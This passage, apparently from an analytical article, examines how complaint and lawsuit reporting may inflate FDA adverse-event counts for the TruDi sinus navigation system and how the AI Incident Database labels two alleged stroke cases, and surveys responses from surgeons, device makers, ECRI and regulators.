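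If a former patient sees an advertisement and complains to Integra about a 2024 operation, the company has to consider whether the complaint requires a report to the FDA. A lawyer's letter can have the same effect. If 50 people complained in one year and each complaint led to a report, TruDi's yearly total would roughly triple, from about 24 to 74, even if the system worked exactly as before.

Reuters stopped counting TruDi reports in November 2025, so its own article can't have inflated its figures, but the two lawsuits, from 2024 and 2025, could have. Recall notices can also prompt complaints. During the 2023 recall, Acclarent asked hospitals to phone its complaint line about any problem they had when using the curette with the affected system, according to the FDA's record.

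An Australian example shows how much reporting behaviour can affect the figures. *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* describes a fault in NAVIO/Cori, a knee replacement system whose software failed to warn surgeons when a planned cut risked notching the thighbone. The regulator's database contains 11 reports of the fault from January to April 2025. Seven of them arrived on 13 February, which suggests that the company sent in a batch, but on a graph of reports by date they would look like a sudden outbreak. The filers also spread the 11 reports over four categories, with only three under software failure, so a search of that category would have missed the other eight.

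Companies also differ in how readily they report. Partly for this reason, *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026), an analysis of 8,617 MAUDE reports on clot-removal catheters, treats its results as relative rankings rather than complication rates.

If someone repeats the TruDi count in 2027, sorting the reports by operation date as well as filing date would reveal any burst of new reports about old operations. This wouldn't remove the bias, because lawyers mostly want recent cases that are still within the time limit for suing. Their clients would add reports to the years after the AI launch and hardly any to the years before it, making the original contrast look even larger. Some of those late reports could still describe real, previously unreported injuries.

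### Two strokes in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses in which AI allegedly played a part, has a separate entry for each stroke. Ralph's became incident 1436 on 28 March 2026, and Fernihough's became incident 1528 on 9 June.

The AI Incident Database's editors worded the alleged cause cautiously. In their first title for Ralph's entry, TruDi "Was Alleged to Have Misguided Sinus Surgery". In the later title, which appears in *Erin Ralph*, the "AI-Enabled" system was alleged to have contributed to her stroke. The new title drops the claim about how the injury happened but emphasizes AI more. *Donna Fernihough* uses the same phrasing for the second stroke. Both entries include the companies' denials.

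The structured fields are blunter. Under a general label of "Alleged", each entry says that companies developed an AI system "which harmed" the patient. Ralph's entry also has a machine-generated classification, based on a list of AI risks from MIT, that gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause and places the case under a lack of capability or robustness. By definition, the entity field covers only how a source presents the risk, but a researcher who downloads thousands of entries and counts that column could easily treat Ralph's stroke as an established AI failure.

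Other details are doubtful too. Both entries list TruPath, the path-drawing feature, among the implicated systems, but the passages Reuters quotes from the two lawsuits don't mention it. Fernihough's entry in the AI Incident Database lists Integra as a developer and leaves out Johnson & Johnson, which owned Acclarent when she had her operation.

The AI Incident Database now lists two news reports for each entry, but the second is Tangermann's retelling of the first and adds no new evidence.

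### Surgeons, industry and government

The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery, the professional body for US ear, nose and throat specialists, doesn't appear to have responded to the investigation. Its position statement on AI (AAO-HNS, 2025), which it approved three months before the article, supports explainable AI, better education for clinicians and disclosure of conflicts of interest. Disclosure is relevant to a surgeon who operates with a product whose maker pays him. Guidance on how to check TruDi's display near the carotid artery would have been more immediately useful to the academy's members.

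Device makers had also set out their position before Reuters published. In September 2025, the FDA asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, with comments due that December. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade groups AdvaMed and MDMA opposed a separate monitoring system for AI. They argued that manufacturers must already handle complaints and monitor quality. Relying on those processes works reasonably well for a screen that freezes but badly for errors that nobody notices, such as a heart monitor's filter hiding a real event. Neither group seems to have replied to the Reuters article.

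ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, has expanded its reporting network to collect errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI, and has asked hospitals and clinicians across the country to take part. It doesn't appear to have issued a statement about TruDi. The charity Patient Safety Learning posted a summary of the Reuters article, writing that the ultrasound software "misidentified" body parts and the heart monitors "failed" to recognize abnormal rhythms. Both claims were allegations, and Medtronic accepts only one missed event.

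No member of Congress seems to have responded publicly to the investigation, and neither does the FDA seem to have done so, apart from the comments its parent department gave Reuters for the article. The agency's later consultation on generative AI concerns a different technology. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a June briefing for lawmakers, mentions neither Reuters nor TruDi. It does cover the dispute over whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor AI after sale, and traces part of it to a 2024 GAO recommendation, so that debate began well before the article. No journal paper citing the investigation appears to have been published by early December 2026, though ten months is a short time in medical publishing.
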